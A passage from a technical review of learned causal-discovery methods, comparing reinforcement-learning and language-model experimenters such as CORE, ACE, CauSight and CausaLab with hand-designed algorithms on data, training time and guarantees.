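With suitable distributions for Y and M, the second system produces the same joint distribution as the first. A network trained on only one of the systems answered correctly for that system, X → Y for the first and Y → X for the second. A network trained on both in equal numbers did no better than chance.

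This follows from the training objective. If a share π of the training systems that fit the data have X → Y, the best probability a network can give that arrow is π. When π is 1, the network looks certain, but only because its training included no system that fits the data but lacks that arrow. The choice of training data therefore plays the same role as the assumptions in a hand-designed algorithm, but is easier to overlook.

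Such pairs are rare, which is why broad training data can still help. Montagna and colleagues consider systems in which the effect is a function of the cause plus noise, possibly followed by an invertible distortion. They show that only a negligible set of these systems can produce the same distribution as a system with the causal direction reversed. Networks trained on a mixture of mechanisms, with the total number of datasets unchanged, had an error rate of about 20% on linear and nonlinear systems, compared with about 50% for networks trained on the wrong class of mechanism.

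The training data can't be made arbitrarily broad, however. Qiao and colleagues restate a theorem that, if the mechanisms are unrestricted, any joint distribution of two variables can arise from either causal direction. *DAG-FM* therefore builds most of its training data from four families of mechanism and proves that, under further conditions, a mixture of them still determines a single graph. It adds a fifth, more general family that the proof doesn't cover, and accuracy drops noticeably when that family supplies more than half of the mechanisms.

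### Whether the argument covers reinforcement learning

Montagna and colleagues studied supervised learning from observations, but their argument applies equally to an agent that learns from rewards. When a CORE agent adds an arrow, it earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the share of training systems with the same history that contain the arrow. This p plays the same role as π. If two systems give the same readings, the best policy draws the graph that was more common in training, and the rewards add no information that would distinguish them.

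Experiments can provide that information, as do(X = 10) did for the two-variable example in the first section. With enough samples, p then moves towards 0 or 1 whatever the original proportions, if training included both systems. An experiment can thus replace an assumption about noise. But the benefit comes from the data, so a supervised model given the same experimental results can use them too.

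Reinforcement learning adds the risk that the agent never learns to experiment. If every noise term in training has the same variance, the agent can infer the direction of each arrow from observation alone, as NOTEARS does, so it gains little from experimenting. On a real system with unequal noise, it would then make the wrong inference and fail to run the experiment that could correct it.

Even when the experiments are good, a network may fail to interpret their results if the system is unlike those it trained on. CORE's linear agents mostly failed on interaction systems even though their interventions were informative. TabCausal's F1 with interventions fell from 0.95 to 0.60 on unfamiliar systems, although the data included at least one intervention on every variable. With 20 variables there were only ten interventional samples per variable, so noise probably accounts for some of the errors,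 but the main test had the same limit.

### Learning to experiment from others' experiments

Supervision can also teach an agent which experiments to run, if someone provides good examples to copy. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues argue that an agent can learn a strategy for finding causes just by watching, even though watching may not be enough to learn the causes in a particular system. The agent can then use that strategy in a new system where it is allowed to intervene.

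They found that agents could learn such strategies from passive data in several settings, particularly when the data included explanations. They made simplifying assumptions in these settings and leave open whether the result would hold without them. They also say that active learning can be much more effective, and they expect agents to develop more robust strategies if trained further in an active setting.

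The main difficulty in applying supervision or imitation to causal discovery is finding a teacher. The true graph provides labels for the arrows but not for the best experiment, which depends on what the agent already knows and how it will use the result. A teacher that already knows the graph has nothing to find out, so its choices may not show how to investigate an unknown one. A network could instead be trained in advance to copy the slow selection rules that Amirinezhad and colleagues compared with their policy. It could then make similar choices almost instantly, but plain imitation would not train it to do better than the rules.

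### What is left for reinforcement learning

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest in choosing experiments, because an early experiment may prove useful only after several later ones, no label marks the best choice, and a good teacher may not exist. But if the simulator is differentiable, gradients through it can train the policy instead, as in GO-CBED. A fixed schedule may also be enough if there are enough experiments to intervene on every variable at least once and each intervention gives a clear result. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when experiments are scarce and the simulator provides outcomes but no gradients.

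Reinforcement learning is also useful for searching with a score that has no gradient, as in the hybrid of Sypniewski and colleagues. It isn't the only option here either, since CD-UCT used a tree search to find better graphs than RL-BIC.

Turning the collected data into a graph does not need reinforcement learning when the training systems come from a simulator, because the true graphs can serve as labels. CORE uses Q-learning both to infer the graph and to choose experiments, even though it has a separate network for each. To test directly what the rewards contribute, one could train the graph network on labels, keep Q-learning for the experiment network, and compare the result with the original CORE on the same test graphs.

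## Language models as causal experimenters

CORE starts training with random weights, so its policy learns everything about experiments from simulated systems. For the policy, several groups now use a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a great deal of scientific writing. Some train the model further on a causal task, while others only prompt it. Only the systems with further training test whether rewards can teach a language model to find causes, because prompting tests what the model already learned in its general training.

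### How a language model acts as a policy

A program describes the current situation in text, and the language model writes the next action. In ACE, Cooper's system, the prompt lists the causal graph, the current error of each estimated mechanism and the last five experiments. The model replies with an intervention such as do(X2 = 1.3). It writes the intervention one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so the probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training can raise or lower that probability, as it can for any other policy.

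This design removes the fixed input size that limits CORE, since a system with more variables only needs a longer prompt. The model can also use the variables' names. If they include "unemployment rate" and "federal funds rate", its training text probably described how the two are related. This helps in practice but complicates testing, because the model may get the direction of an arrow from its training text instead of discovering it from data.

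### CauSight: rewards for a correct graph

In *CauSight*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw causal graphs of the objects in photographs. If a laptop is holding up a stack of books, the graph has an arrow from the laptop to the books, because removing the laptop would make the books fall. Fifty annotators labelled such relations in about 32,000 images.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that accepts images and text. A larger model wrote out step-by-step solutions for 6,000 training images, using tree search to find good ones. The researchers kept the 3,631 solutions that beat a direct answer and fine-tuned the smaller model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the other 7,447 images, with this reward:

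λ_r × recall + λ_p × precision + λ_f × format

Recall is the share of true arrows found, and precision is the share of drawn arrows that are correct. The last term rewards output that a program can read.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, five in this case, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

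A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

If four answers receive a reward of 0.2 and one receives 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2. The best answer gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, so training makes the best answer more likely. If all five receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, which is one reason to fine-tune a weak model on examples first.

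The table gives average scores, in percent, on two sets of test images, one of them from a collection not used in training.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Step-by-step examples only | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.5 | 43.7 | 28.6 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning (CauSight) | 31.2 | 45.5 | 34.4 |
| Annotators' graphs as labels | 11.7 | 17.2 | 12.9 |

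The reinforcement stage raised F1 from 7.0 to 34.4. GPT-4.1, without any special training, scored 9.2.

Rewards worked better than labels for CauSight, even though labels give a network like AVICI much more information. AVICI outputs a separate probability for each arrow, and each arrow has its own label. CauSight instead writes its graph as text that includes the coordinates of every object. Many different texts can describe the same graph, and fine-tuning on labels trains the model to match the annotators' version token by token, whereas the reward depends mainly on which arrows are right. Fine-tuning on finished graphs also gives the model no practice in reasoning before it answers.

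Much of the improvement came from locating objects better. An arrow counts as correct only if the model has drawn boxes in roughly the right places around both objects. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best recall each model could have achieved with the objects it had located. On the familiar image collection, this limit rose from 5.7% for the original model to 37.2% for CauSight. The original model's actual recall was 4.7%, about four fifths of its limit. At the same ratio, CauSight's better boxes alone would have raised recall to about 31%, and its actual recall was 34.2%. Locating objects and judging causation are hard to separate completely, because a model may leave out an object that it sees but considers causally irrelevant.

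CauSight runs no experiments and receives no measurements. It shows that rewarding correct arrows can train a language model to draw graphs, but the arrows represent physical relations that a person can recognise in a single picture.

### ACE: preferences between experiments

ACE has the opposite limitation, because it chooses experiments but doesn't look for the graph. Cooper assumes the graph is known and uses the experiments to estimate the mechanisms. For each variable that has causes, a small neural network learns to predict the variable's value from those causes.

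At each step, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters proposes four interventions. The program runs each one on the system, trains a copy of the mechanism networks on the result, and measures how much the copy's total error falls. This reduction makes up most of an intervention's score, with small bonuses for variety and for targeting poorly understood variables. The program then uses the result of the best intervention to update the real mechanism networks, and records the best and worst interventions as a preference pair.

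Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, then trains the language model on these pairs by minimising

−log σ(β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the better proposal, y_l is the worse one, π is the current policy, π_ref is an earlier copy of it, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the better proposal more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the earlier copy. The formula doesn't include the size of the difference between the two proposals' scores.

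On a five-variable system, ACE's median total error across five runs was 0.61. Its mean was 0.92, raised by one run that failed to learn a quadratic mechanism. A Bayesian method that picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain had a median of 1.99, and an agent trained with PPO had a median of 2.06 and a mean of 2.08. Rotating through the variables gave 2.09.

Cooper attributes PPO's poor result to shrinking rewards. As the mechanism networks improve, each experiment reduces their error by less, and the average reduction falls about 500-fold during training. PPO's critic has to predict these rewards, and its predictions soon become far too high. The ranking of experiments can stay the same even as the rewards shrink. For example, four experiments might reduce the error by 100, 60, 20 and 10 early on, and by 0.2, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02 later. Cooper proves that the ranking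 stays the same for rewards of the form f(t) × g(a), where f shrinks over time and g depends only on the experiment.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that preferences are necessary. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels f(t) in the same way. CAASL also trains critics on information gains that tend to shrink, but it starts with a new system in every episode, so the critics can learn to predict the decline. The formula also describes ACE's rewards only roughly. If the bonuses made up a tenth of the score at first and stayed the same size, a 500-fold fall in information gain would reduce its share of the score to about 2%.

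### What ACE learned

In the five-variable system, the mechanisms that matter most are

X₂ = 2X₁ + 1

X₃ = 0.5X₁ − X₂ + sin(X₂)

with a little noise in each. Without interventions, X₂ is almost exactly determined by X₁, so the data can't show how much each contributes to X₃. Setting X₁ doesn't help, because X₂ follows it. Setting X₂ breaks the connection. ACE directed 99.8% of its interventions at X₁ and X₂, which Cooper presents as a strategy that the policy discovered for itself.

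Because the system never changed, the policy could have learned to favor these two variables regardless of its results. A rule that only ever set X₁ or X₂ would have been a useful comparison.

The other methods' results are also harder to explain than they seem. A random policy sets X₂ in about a fifth of its experiments, which should give plenty of data about X₃ over 171 episodes. But after each experiment, the mechanism networks train only on the latest batch of experimental data and occasional observations. They may lose what they learned from earlier experiments, which would favour a policy that keeps returning to the same variables.

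ACE also gets the results of four experiments at each step, although only one counts towards its budget. This can't fully explain its lead, because random proposals with the same advantage gave an error of 2.10. Cooper suggests that random proposals include a good experiment on X₁ or X₂ only about 10% of the time. But at least one of four random proposals will target one of those variables 87% of the time, since 1 − (3/5)⁴ = 0.87. So either the chosen values matter a great deal, or something other than the targets explains the gap.

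On a 30-variable system, ACE's lowest error averaged 1.95 over three runs, compared with 5.80 for random experiments. By the end of training, its average error had risen to 4.13, with wide variation between runs.

Training adapts ACE to one system, and in this respect ACE is more like RL-BIC than CORE. Its results don't show that a language model can learn an experimental procedure and then, with its weights frozen, apply that procedure to a new system.

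### Other training with checkable rewards

*PertReason* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to predict how a perturbation affects a cell. Four fifths of the reward depends on the answer and one fifth on recovering known regulatory interactions. A correct pair earns 1 point with the correct sign (activation or repression), 0.4 with no sign, and 0.25 with the wrong sign. Guessing the sign at random earns 0.625 on average, more than omitting it. This part of the reward is averaged only over the known interactions, so unlike CauSight's reward, it doesn't penalize listing false ones.

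In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train models on causal questions, some of which had random symbols as variable names. A version trained only on questions with meaningful names did significantly worse. The random symbols probably made the model rely on the stated relationships instead of on what it already associated with the words.

*Reasoning Gym* (2025), a library of tasks for reinforcement learning, includes a puzzle based on the "blicket detector" from child psychology. Certain objects, called blickets, make the detector light up. The model reads the results of several trials and must say whether a new combination of objects would turn on the light, or whether the evidence is insufficient. A program can check the answer, but the model doesn't choose the trials.

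Earlier results on blickets suggest that generalisation will be difficult. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a study in which deep reinforcement learning agents learned the causal structures they were trained on but failed on held-out ones. In another study, language-model agents reliably inferred the rule when any one blicket could activate the detector, but failed when it took a combination.

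### CauScientist: a prompted model with a statistical check

*CauScientist: Teaching LLMs to Respect Data for Causal Discovery* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prompts Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to improve a causal graph, without training them. The program starts with either the model's own guess or a graph from a data-driven method such as AVICI, whichever has the better BIC score. The model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. The program accepts the change only if it creates no cycle and improves the score. It lists rejected proposals in the next prompt so that the model doesn't repeat them.

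The largest test used Alarm, a network with 37 variables and 46 arrows. Qwen3-32B, given only the variables' names, made 61.8 errors on average, more than the 46 an empty graph would make. AVICI made 19.4, and CauScientist, starting from AVICI's graph, made 17.8. (All error counts in this section treat a reversed arrow as one error.) The abstract reports a 44.0% reduction relative to the language model, but 44.0 is the difference in the number of errors, and the percentage reduction is 71%. The reduction relative to AVICI, the more useful comparison, is 8%.

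A better score doesn't guarantee a better graph. When the program used FCI, a relative of PC, instead of AVICI, adding Qwen3-32B raised the average number of errors on Alarm from 30.0 to 31.2.

Both language models drew the correct graph for a well-known five-variable network about cancer without any data. The prompts in these tests name the subject or dataset, and the networks have appeared in textbooks and papers for years, so the models may have reproduced the answers from their training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model would contribute less if the variables had no meaningful names.

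CauScientist doesn't choose its experiments either, because the researchers had already chosen them, one on each variable. *AgentCBO* (2026) restricts the language model more explicitly, letting it propose graphs but not select interventions or see their results.

### CausaLab: right predictions from wrong graphs

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests prompted models that do choose experiments. It uses an artificial laboratory in which the properties of crystals affect one another and a resonance frequency. The program generates a new causal system with three to seven variables for each episode, so remembered facts about real crystals don't help. In the standard setup, the agent sees two earlier records and can run up to 4(k − 1) experiments on one crystal, where k is the number of variables. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal. After every step, the agent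 writes down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency, so the researchers can score the graph separately from the prediction.

An intervention here changes a variable's base value without cutting the variable off from its causes. If the agent requests a temperature of 10, the program adds the effects of the temperature's causes to that number. The agent therefore can't hold a variable fixed the way do(X = 10) would.

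The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2-high, and Qwen3.5 with and without its thinking mode. GPT-5.2-high was the best overall, but with seven variables its accuracy fell to 64% and its graphs contained 4.8 errors on average.

Predictions and graphs often differed in quality. On six-variable systems, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time when it had only observations, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.47. With a mix of observations and interventions, its prediction accuracy was 80% and its graph F1 was 0.80.

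A model can predict the frequency without knowing the full graph because it can see the second crystal's other properties. In a linear system with five properties, the frequency depends on at most five weights and a constant, which can be calculated from six suitable records if there is no noise. The resulting equation doesn't show which arrows connect the properties to one another.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-designed series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable systems, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The researchers conclude that data from good experiments can't replace choosing experiments as the evidence comes in. But the model may have used the extra data to fit the frequency equation and done less to work out the rest of the graph.

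Changing the mechanisms from linear to quadratic cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 48% to 24%, but its graphs were about as good as before. CORE's linear agents could no longer recover the graph when the mechanisms changed. The comparison isn't quite fair to CORE, because the CausaLab prompt includes the type of equation to expect.

Agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. The failed runs usually ended with equations that contradicted the agent's own data. Requiring one check against the data before the final answer raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. That is about six more correct answers on at most 50 systems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

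### Language models against PC with interventions

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares language models with a hand-designed experimenter on 48 test systems, which have four to seven variables, linear mechanisms and normally distributed noise. Each agent receives 15 to 50 observations and can then run a few experiments. Each experiment fixes one variable and returns 10 to 25 samples. The budget is the minimum number of experiments needed to determine the direction of every causal link, plus up to two more.

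The hand-designed method runs the PC algorithm, then repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most undirected edges, setting it to three above its average. If a neighbour's average moves by more than 0.5, the method points the edge towards that neighbour. Otherwise, it points the edge the other way. The language models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each worked either from the raw numbers alone or with tools for computing correlations and testing independence.

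| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with greedy interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 46.0% | 22.7% | 28.0% | 8.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 48.0% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 6.58 |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |
| Empty graph | – | 0% | 0% | 6.83 |

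The last row follows from the number of arrows at each level of difficulty and isn't from the paper. By SHD, only PC with interventions clearly beat the empty graph. GPT-5.4 with tools did slightly better than the empty graph, and the other three language-model agents would have made fewer errors by drawing no arrows.

Being allowed to intervene didn't help the language models when they worked from the raw numbers alone. Sonnet's F1 was 36.1% without interventions and 31.7% with them, and GPT-5.4's was almost the same either way. With the tools, interventions raised Sonnet's F1 from 15.0% to 28.0% and GPT-5.4's from 13.3% to 18.8%, but both models scored lower than they did without tools. Interventions raised PC's F1 from 13.6% to 42.7%. The tools made the models run more tests and fewer experiments, and the models also drew fewer arrows.

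Sonnet did beat PC with interventions at the two levels that had only 15 observations, 36.9% to 30.7% and 31.9% to 15.2%. Independence tests are unreliable with so little data, and each level had only eight systems.

Sonnet may also have had a clue that PC does not use. All the variables at a given level have the same noise variance, and the weights range from 0.5 to 2 in size, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. A model that reads the raw numbers could use these differences in variance. Adding the sortnregress baseline from Reisach and colleagues would show how much of the graph this clue reveals.

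Newer models have since overtaken those tested on both benchmarks, so the scores don't show the limit of what prompting can achieve. Neither study trained a model on its task, although Deb and colleagues suggest their environment could be used for reinforcement learning.

### An argument that some training methods must fail

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that more training wouldn't solve the problem. They consider models that read a description of correlations and independences and decide whether a causal claim follows. They say supervised fine-tuning, DPO and learning from examples in the prompt all produce "kernel-type" predictors, which compute a fixed set of features from a text and score it by their weighted sum.

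If two texts have almost the same features, their scores must be close. Let δ measure how different the features are, κ their maximum length, and B the maximum size of the weights. Then

difference in scores ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

With Bκ = 10, the scores can differ by up to 2 when δ is 0.02, but by only up to 0.2 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the description gets longer while the part that separates the right answer from the wrong one stays short. Keeping the scores a fixed distance apart would then require ever larger weights.

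The inequality is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if training leaves the model's features nearly unchanged, an idealisation known as lazy training. Roy and Parbhoo note that networks must leave this regime to learn new features, and they don't prove that real fine-tuning stays within it. A model can also answer correctly when the difference in scores is small, as long as the right option scores higher.

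Another problem is that the argument depends on shared text and not on anything specific to causality. It would apply to any yes-or-no question about a long document, including many that language models answer well.

Their main example is also mistaken. They say that a chain and a fork on the same three variables have identical descriptions but require opposite answers, and that the two graphs aren't Markov equivalent. The graphs are equivalent, so no method could tell them apart from the description. The task also asks whether a claim holds in every graph that fits the description, so the same claim paired with the same description always has the same correct answer.

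Fine-tuned models do very well on familiar questions from Corr2Cause, the benchmark that Roy and Parbhoo use, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that they fail when someone only relabels the variables. This failure looks more like reliance on superficial patterns than a limit on what the models can represent.

### A-CBO and real experiments

Roy and Parbhoo's alternative, A-CBO, prompts a frozen language model to propose candidate graphs, then asks it a series of simpler questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A. A separate program chooses the question that best divides the candidates, then uses the answer to update their probabilities. Suppose two graphs are equally likely and the program assumes that the model is right 90% of the time. One answer in favour of the first graph raises its probability to 90%, and a second raises it to 98.8%.

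On Corr2Cause, breaking up the problem with A-CBO raised GLM-5.1's F1 from 34.2, when it answered directly, to 93.2. A fine-tuned model scored 92.0. On larger graphs, A-CBO was right 83% of the time and a fine-tuned model 52%. But the correct answer to every question in that test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

A-CBO "intervenes" by asking a language model questions, without changing or measuring a system. The model answers from the original description alone, which is the same for equivalent graphs. When a question has different correct answers for a chain and the reversed chain, a model that is usually right if the truth is the chain must usually be wrong if the truth is the reverse. The proof that A-CBO finds the right graph assumes that the model is right more than half the time, which can't hold for both graphs. Repeating the question doesn't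 help, because the same misunderstanding can produce the same wrong answer, and the program counts each answer as new evidence.

The theorem also creates a problem for A-CBO itself. A-CBO's questions include the same long description, followed by a short "yes" or "no", so by the paper's reasoning about shared text, those two answers should also be almost impossible to separate.

A policy that runs real experiments can receive different inputs from graphs that produce identical observations. In the first section's example, setting Y separated a chain from a fork. The theorem's premise that the inputs are nearly identical then no longer holds. The theorem also doesn't cover reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO or CORE's Q-learning. ACE does use DPO, but to rank experiments on a known graph, not to decide between graphs. Experimental results can still look alike if an effect is weak and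 the noise is strong, in which case the remedy is more samples or a larger intervention.

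## Comparing learned and hand-designed procedures on data, time and guarantees

Someone studying a new system can train a policy or run an existing algorithm. Published comparisons are a poor guide to this choice because the methods often differ in how much data they receive, whether they can choose experiments, and how much prior information they have about the systems. Reported speeds for learned procedures also tend to exclude training time.

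### Training time and the break-even point

A trained MCD agent produces a graph in an average of 23 milliseconds for three variables and 30 for four on a consumer notebook. Sauter and colleagues contrast this with existing algorithms, which can take minutes. CORE takes between 18 and 34 milliseconds, depending on network size and episode length. These times come from simulations, where experiments return results immediately, but in a laboratory where each experiment takes a day, a few minutes of computing would hardly matter.

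Training takes far longer. CORE needed 51 minutes for three variables, about two hours for five, 23 hours for eight and 30 hours for ten. (Sauter and colleagues state a limit of 25 hours, so the ten-variable run apparently exceeded it.) The number of problems that a user must solve before training pays off is

training time / (time per problem with the hand-designed algorithm − time per problem with the policy)

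With 25 hours of training, or 1,500 minutes, and one minute saved on each problem, the policy breaks even after 1,500 problems. The result depends heavily on the speed of the alternative:

| Time saved per problem | 51 minutes of training | 25 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,060 | 90,000 | 108,000 |
| 1 minute | 51 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 25 | 30 |

If the hand-designed algorithm is faster than the policy, training never pays off.

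These figures understate the time needed to develop a policy because they include only one successful training run. If the researchers need ten runs to find good settings, the break-even point is ten times higher. Each CORE policy also works for only one number of variables. Training policies for three, four, five, eight and ten variables took about 58 hours in total and left no policy for six, seven or nine.

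Many users can share one trained model. AVICI's weights are public, so a user whose systems resemble its training data does not need to train a model. A policy could also save experiments instead of computing time. If it saved two one-hour experiments on each system, the time saved would exceed 25 hours of training after 13 systems. No test of MCD or CORE has shown such a saving over a well-planned series of experiments.

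### Matching the amount of data

In MCD's main test, the hand-designed algorithms received thousands of samples per system. Sauter and colleagues repeated the three-variable test with much smaller samples, to see how the algorithms would do with about as little data as MCD:

| Method | Samples per system | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | about 20, including 17 interventions on average | 1.28 |
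| ENCO | 4 observations and 17 samples from an intervention on each variable | 2.40 |
| NOTEARS | 20 observations | 2.84 |
| DCDI | 17 samples from an intervention on each variable | 3.46 |

The match is only approximate. DCDI had 51 samples and ENCO had 55, each more than twice as many as MCD. But neither they nor NOTEARS could choose their experiments, and NOTEARS can't use interventions at all.

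ENCO and DCDI could not choose their experiments, but this probably did not handicap them much. Their experiments covered all three variables equally, while MCD never set the second one. MCD's main advantage was more likely that it had trained on systems with the same range of weights and noise as the test systems. The version of DCDI tested used a flexible neural network, which had to learn from 51 samples that the mechanisms were linear.

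A fairer baseline would use as much information about the generator as MCD could learn. Because there are only 25 possible graphs, a program could calculate the probability of the data under each one, averaging over the generator's weights and noise levels. It could then find the probability of each arrow and draw those with a probability above one half. If a reversed arrow counts as two errors, no other method would make fewer errors on average from the same data. Running this program on MCD's samples would show how many of MCD's 1.28 errors were unavoidable with so little data.

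ENCO's score is also hard to interpret. With less data, DCDI and NOTEARS made more errors, as expected, but ENCO made fewer, and its average fell from 3.18 to 2.40. The appendix to the MCD paper calls this an anomaly and doesn't explain it. One of ENCO's developers checked the code that connected the two programs and suggested different settings, but these made no significant difference. Perhaps ENCO drew fewer arrows when it had less data, which would have moved its score towards the empty graph's average of 1.92. This is a guess, because Sauter and colleagues don't report the number of arrows. Until someone finds the cause, MCD's lead over ENCO is weak evidence that the learned procedure is better.

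### A benchmark with shared data

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested several methods on the same simulated data. The data included a knockdown of every gene, so no method suffered from a poor choice of targets. The learned method was the supervised model AVICI.

The benchmark's main score, F0.5, resembles F1 but gives more weight to precision. On networks of ten genes without measurement noise, AVICI scored 0.92 and DCDI 0.90, a difference well within the margin of error. GIES scored 0.76. Mean Difference, a simple method that compares each gene's average activity with and without a knockdown, scored 0.80. The AVICI model in this test had trained on general causal systems, not on the gene simulator, so its result is a good sign for learned procedures.

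AVICI and DCDI, however, became competitive only with about 2,800 samples on ten genes and 4,400 on 40 genes, whereas the amount of data made little difference to GIES and Mean Difference. The scoring also favoured AVICI and Mean Difference, because Sprengel and Velten reported their best results over all possible cutoffs, while GIES and DCDI were each scored on a single graph. Finding the best cutoff requires the true graph, which a user wouldn't have.

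Time limits mattered more on larger networks. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes, and GIES did not finish on scale-free networks of more than 80. A pretrained model has an advantage at these sizes, but so does Mean Difference, which needs no training. Sprengel and Velten found that performance remained unreliable on real data from melanoma cells.

### Exact recovery without noise

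CORE's main test has an even stronger hand-designed opponent, the matrix calculation described earlier. A three-variable example shows how it works.

Suppose the arrows are X → Y with a weight of 1.5, Y → Z with a weight of 2, and X → Z with a weight of 0.5. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that the total effect of one unit of X on Z is found by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. Here that is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5.

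An experimenter who sets each variable to 20 in turn gets these readings:

| Intervention | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 20) | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| do(Y = 20) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| do(Z = 20) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Dividing every reading by 20 gives the matrix of total effects, T, which is the same matrix as E in the earlier discussion of CORE's errors. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, use the same relation between total effects and direct weights, and so do Guo and Dong (2025), in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*, except that they count a variable's effect on itself as zero. As before, the weights are

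W = I − T⁻¹

Each row below shows the effects of one variable on X, Y and Z, in that order:

| Variable | T | T⁻¹ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1.5, 3.5 | 1, −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Y | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Z | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column contains the three original weights. Without an arrow from X to Z, the total effect would be 3 instead of 3.5, and the calculated direct weight would be 0.

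Sauter and colleagues don't include this calculation, but their main test meets all its conditions: linear mechanisms, no noise or hidden variables, and an agent that can set any variable. An intervention removes the arrows into its target, but this doesn't change the target's effects on other variables, because no path in an acyclic graph leads back to where it started. I − W always has an inverse, also because the graph is acyclic.

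Ten interventions and one matrix inversion therefore recover every arrow in a ten-variable system, whereas CORE averaged 5.16 errors with 15 samples. The inversion takes well under a millisecond, so CORE can't save time here either.

In the five-variable episode described earlier, the calculation also finds the arrow that the agent missed and gives it a weight of 0.92, close to the true 0.91.

The experimenter knows from the start that the systems are linear and free of noise, whereas CORE had to learn how to interpret its readings. The comparison shows that CORE's main test doesn't require a learned procedure, though learning could still be useful on harder systems.

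### What noise changes

With noise, every reading contains an error, and the calculation passes these errors on to the weights. In the example, the direct effect of X on Z is the total effect minus the part that goes through Y:

3.5 − 1.5 × 2 = 0.5

Suppose Y and Z have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the experimenter takes one sample from each intervention. The noise in Y almost cancels, because it affects both the total effect and the indirect part. What remains is the noise in Z from two separate experiments, which gives the estimate a standard error of about

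√(1 + 1.5²) × 0.5 / c

where c is the value of the intervention. This is 0.045 when c is 20 and 0.18 when c is 5. If the experimenter draws an arrow whenever the estimated weight is above 0.25, half the smallest weight in CORE's systems, a value of 20 almost never leads to a mistake. A value of 5 misses this arrow about 8% of the time. Taking 16 samples from each intervention would reduce the error as much as raising the value from 5 to 20.

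CORE's noisy three-variable systems have noise of roughly this size, and the agent trained on them with interventions of 20 still averaged 0.8 errors. Based on the formula, noise alone seems to have caused few of these errors, so the network probably caused the rest.

Simple inversion can fail on large systems, because the errors in thousands of measured effects combine and the matrix may not have a usable inverse. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network* (Brown, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called inspre to handle this. It looks for two matrices, U and V, that are inverses of each other. U must stay close to the measured effects, with less weight on uncertain measurements, and a penalty keeps most entries of V at zero. The method then reads the arrows from V. This works because a graph with few arrows has a T⁻¹ with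 few nonzero entries.

Brown and colleagues tested inspre on systems of 50 variables, with 100 samples from an intervention on each variable and 5,000 from the undisturbed system. On acyclic graphs without hidden variables, inspre had the lowest average SHD of the methods they compared. It ran in seconds, while comparable methods took up to ten hours. It did poorly when both the effects and the interventions were weak, and it requires an intervention on every variable. Brown and colleagues also applied it to data on 788 genes, far more variables than MCD or CORE can handle.

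A learned policy needs many more problems to break even against a hand-designed method of this kind. If inspre took ten seconds per problem, a policy with 25 hours of training would have to solve about 9,000 problems before its total time matched inspre's, even if its graphs were just as good.

### What PC and GES guarantee

PC and GES have proofs that cover every system that meets their assumptions. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) states that algorithms of this type are pointwise consistent for the Markov equivalence class, meaning that for any given system, the probability of returning the wrong class falls to zero as the number of observations grows.

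The proofs assume faithfulness, no cycles, no hidden common causes, and an unbiased sample, meaning that a case's chance of inclusion doesn't depend on the variables.

Even then, the guarantee doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for every system, because a causal effect can be so weak that a million observations won't reveal it. An experimenter with 20 samples can't get an error rate from the proof.

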